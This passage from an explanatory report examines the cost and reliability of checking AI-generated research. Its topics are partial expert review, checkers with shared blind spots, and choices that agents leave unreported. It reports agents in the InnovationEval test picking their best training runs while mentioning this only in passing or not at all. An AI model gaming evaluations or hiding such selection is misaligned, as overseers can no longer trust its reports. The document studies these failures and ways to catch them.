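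People can also review only a random share of the disputes that a checker raises. Huang and colleagues calculated how accurate their labels would have been if experts had examined only some of the cases where an agent disagreed with the current label. After three rounds, accuracy on the claims with known answers would have been 76.2% if experts had reviewed a quarter of the disputes, 85.3% with half and 89.5% with three quarters, compared with 90.9% when they reviewed them all. Reviewing the last quarter therefore added only 1.4 percentage points, although any of those disputes could have concerned an important claim.

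### Why a second checker may add little

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose both miss the same 15% of errors, perhaps because the evidence is behind a paywall, and each misses another 5% for unrelated reasons. Together they still miss a little over 15%, and a third checker of the same kind would hardly lower that figure.

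The second checker also adds false alarms. If two checkers had DeepFact-Eval's error rates and made independent mistakes, flagging any claim that either one rejected would cut the number of unsupported claims passed in the 300-claim report from 17 to about four. But false alarms would rise from 26 to about 49, and the reader would need three more hours. If the two checkers miss the same errors and raise different false alarms, the second one adds work for the reader without catching any more errors.

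Evidence on checkers' shared misses is limited. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes earlier experiments on AI reviewers. In one, a second round of review by the same model made the results worse, and false alarms rose by 62%. The proposed explanation is that the model reinforced its own mistaken confidence instead of seeing the work afresh. In another experiment, the reviewing model started a new session and saw only the work, not the conversation that produced it. On 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors, its combined score for precision and recall was 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a review in the same session, but the difference was not statistically significant.

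Using a different model may help more. *Beyond fabrication* summarises the research as showing that a second model can find errors the first one misses, but that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. Huang and colleagues had one agent compare its verdicts with another agent's and choose between them. In every pairing, this gave better results than the audited agent's verdicts alone, and it made little difference whether the stronger agent reviewed the weaker one or the reverse. The researchers conclude that the results were limited by the evidence the two agents had found, rather than by their ability to judge it. Two checkers that use the same search engine may both miss a document it doesn't return, even if the models come from different companies.

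Checkers that work in very different ways seem to share fewer mistakes. In the number-tracing test in *Beyond fabrication*, the program that matches words accepted six of the 35 unsupported numbers and Claude accepted 11. They shared one of these mistakes, and about two would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. People and agents can also complement each other. On Huang and colleagues' claims with known answers, the students were wrong on 39% at first and the first agent was wrong on 27%. Both were wrong on 11%, which is the overlap expected by chance. The samples are small, but they suggest pairing a model with a person or a simple program before adding another model.

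Requiring two reviewers to agree has had mixed results. Huang and colleagues changed a label only when a human and an agent reviewer both accepted the change. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in one round and fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the next, because the rule blocked some good corrections as well as bad ones.

CEDAR's schedule assumes that one method's failures are unrelated to another's. Jayasekara and Trummer set it to aim for 99% accuracy, but if the error counts inferred above are right, CEDAR's verdicts were correct for about 91% of the 392 claims. Shared failures may explain part of the gap, and queries that looked plausible but were wrong may explain the rest. The researchers acknowledge that trying different methods works better in practice than repeating one, so when several schedules meet the target, CEDAR picks from those with the most variety.

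### What an agent leaves out

The costs so far are for checking claims that appear in the document. A more autonomous agent also makes more choices that the document doesn't mention. Checking every sentence doesn't reveal those choices, even if each check costs very little.

The research group Epoch AI ran into this problem with InnovationEval, which tests whether AI agents can discover a new machine learning technique without help. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports the first results, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarise them in an article with the same title. The agents had to match the gains from a recent method they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best efforts reached 15% of those gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computer time.

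According to *Beyond fabrication*, which reviews the case, the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their records show they were aware of it. Little of the agents' claimed improvement remained once the evaluation removed the selection its rules did not allow.

This kind of selection grows with autonomy, even if the agent reports every number accurately. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and repeated runs score 70% on average, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five runs will average about 71.2%, the best of 20 about 71.9%, and the best of 100 about 72.5%. An agent with a larger budget will therefore tend to report a larger improvement from a method that doesn't work.

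The checks on numbers would pass such a result. The 72.5% is in the logs under the right method, so a tracing program could certify it, and repeating that exact run might well reproduce it. The paper also needs to say that the agent picked this run out of 100.

One remedy is to rerun the method a few times with new random starting points. If every rerun is counted, not just the best ones, the average should fall back to about 70%. Five reruns would usually expose the problem whether the agent had tried 20 runs or 100, so the cost of this check depends on the price of one run, not on how many runs the agent tried. Another remedy is to count the runs from a record the agent doesn't write, such as the computer provider's list of jobs.

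Other hidden choices are harder to test. An analysis might involve ten decisions, such as which patients to exclude, with three reasonable options for each. Changing one decision at a time takes 20 extra analyses, but trying every combination takes 59,049. The 20 analyses could miss a case where two changes reverse the result only when made together.

A literature report can also leave out studies that contradict it, and their number doesn't depend on the report's length. The cost of checking for these omissions may be easier to control, because a long report usually has only a few main conclusions and a checker could search for evidence against each of those instead of each sentence. Eight such searches at DeepFact-Eval's price per claim would cost less than $10. A proper search for missing studies would probably cost more and would still miss unpublished results.

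Sometimes the report doesn't answer the original question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who had written the two papers graded the agents' work, and *Beyond fabrication* reports that they rejected both submissions. A program could have confirmed that the code ran and that the numbers matched the logs, but here people who had already worked on the questions judged whether the agents had answered them. Few readers of an AI-written report will have such people to ask.
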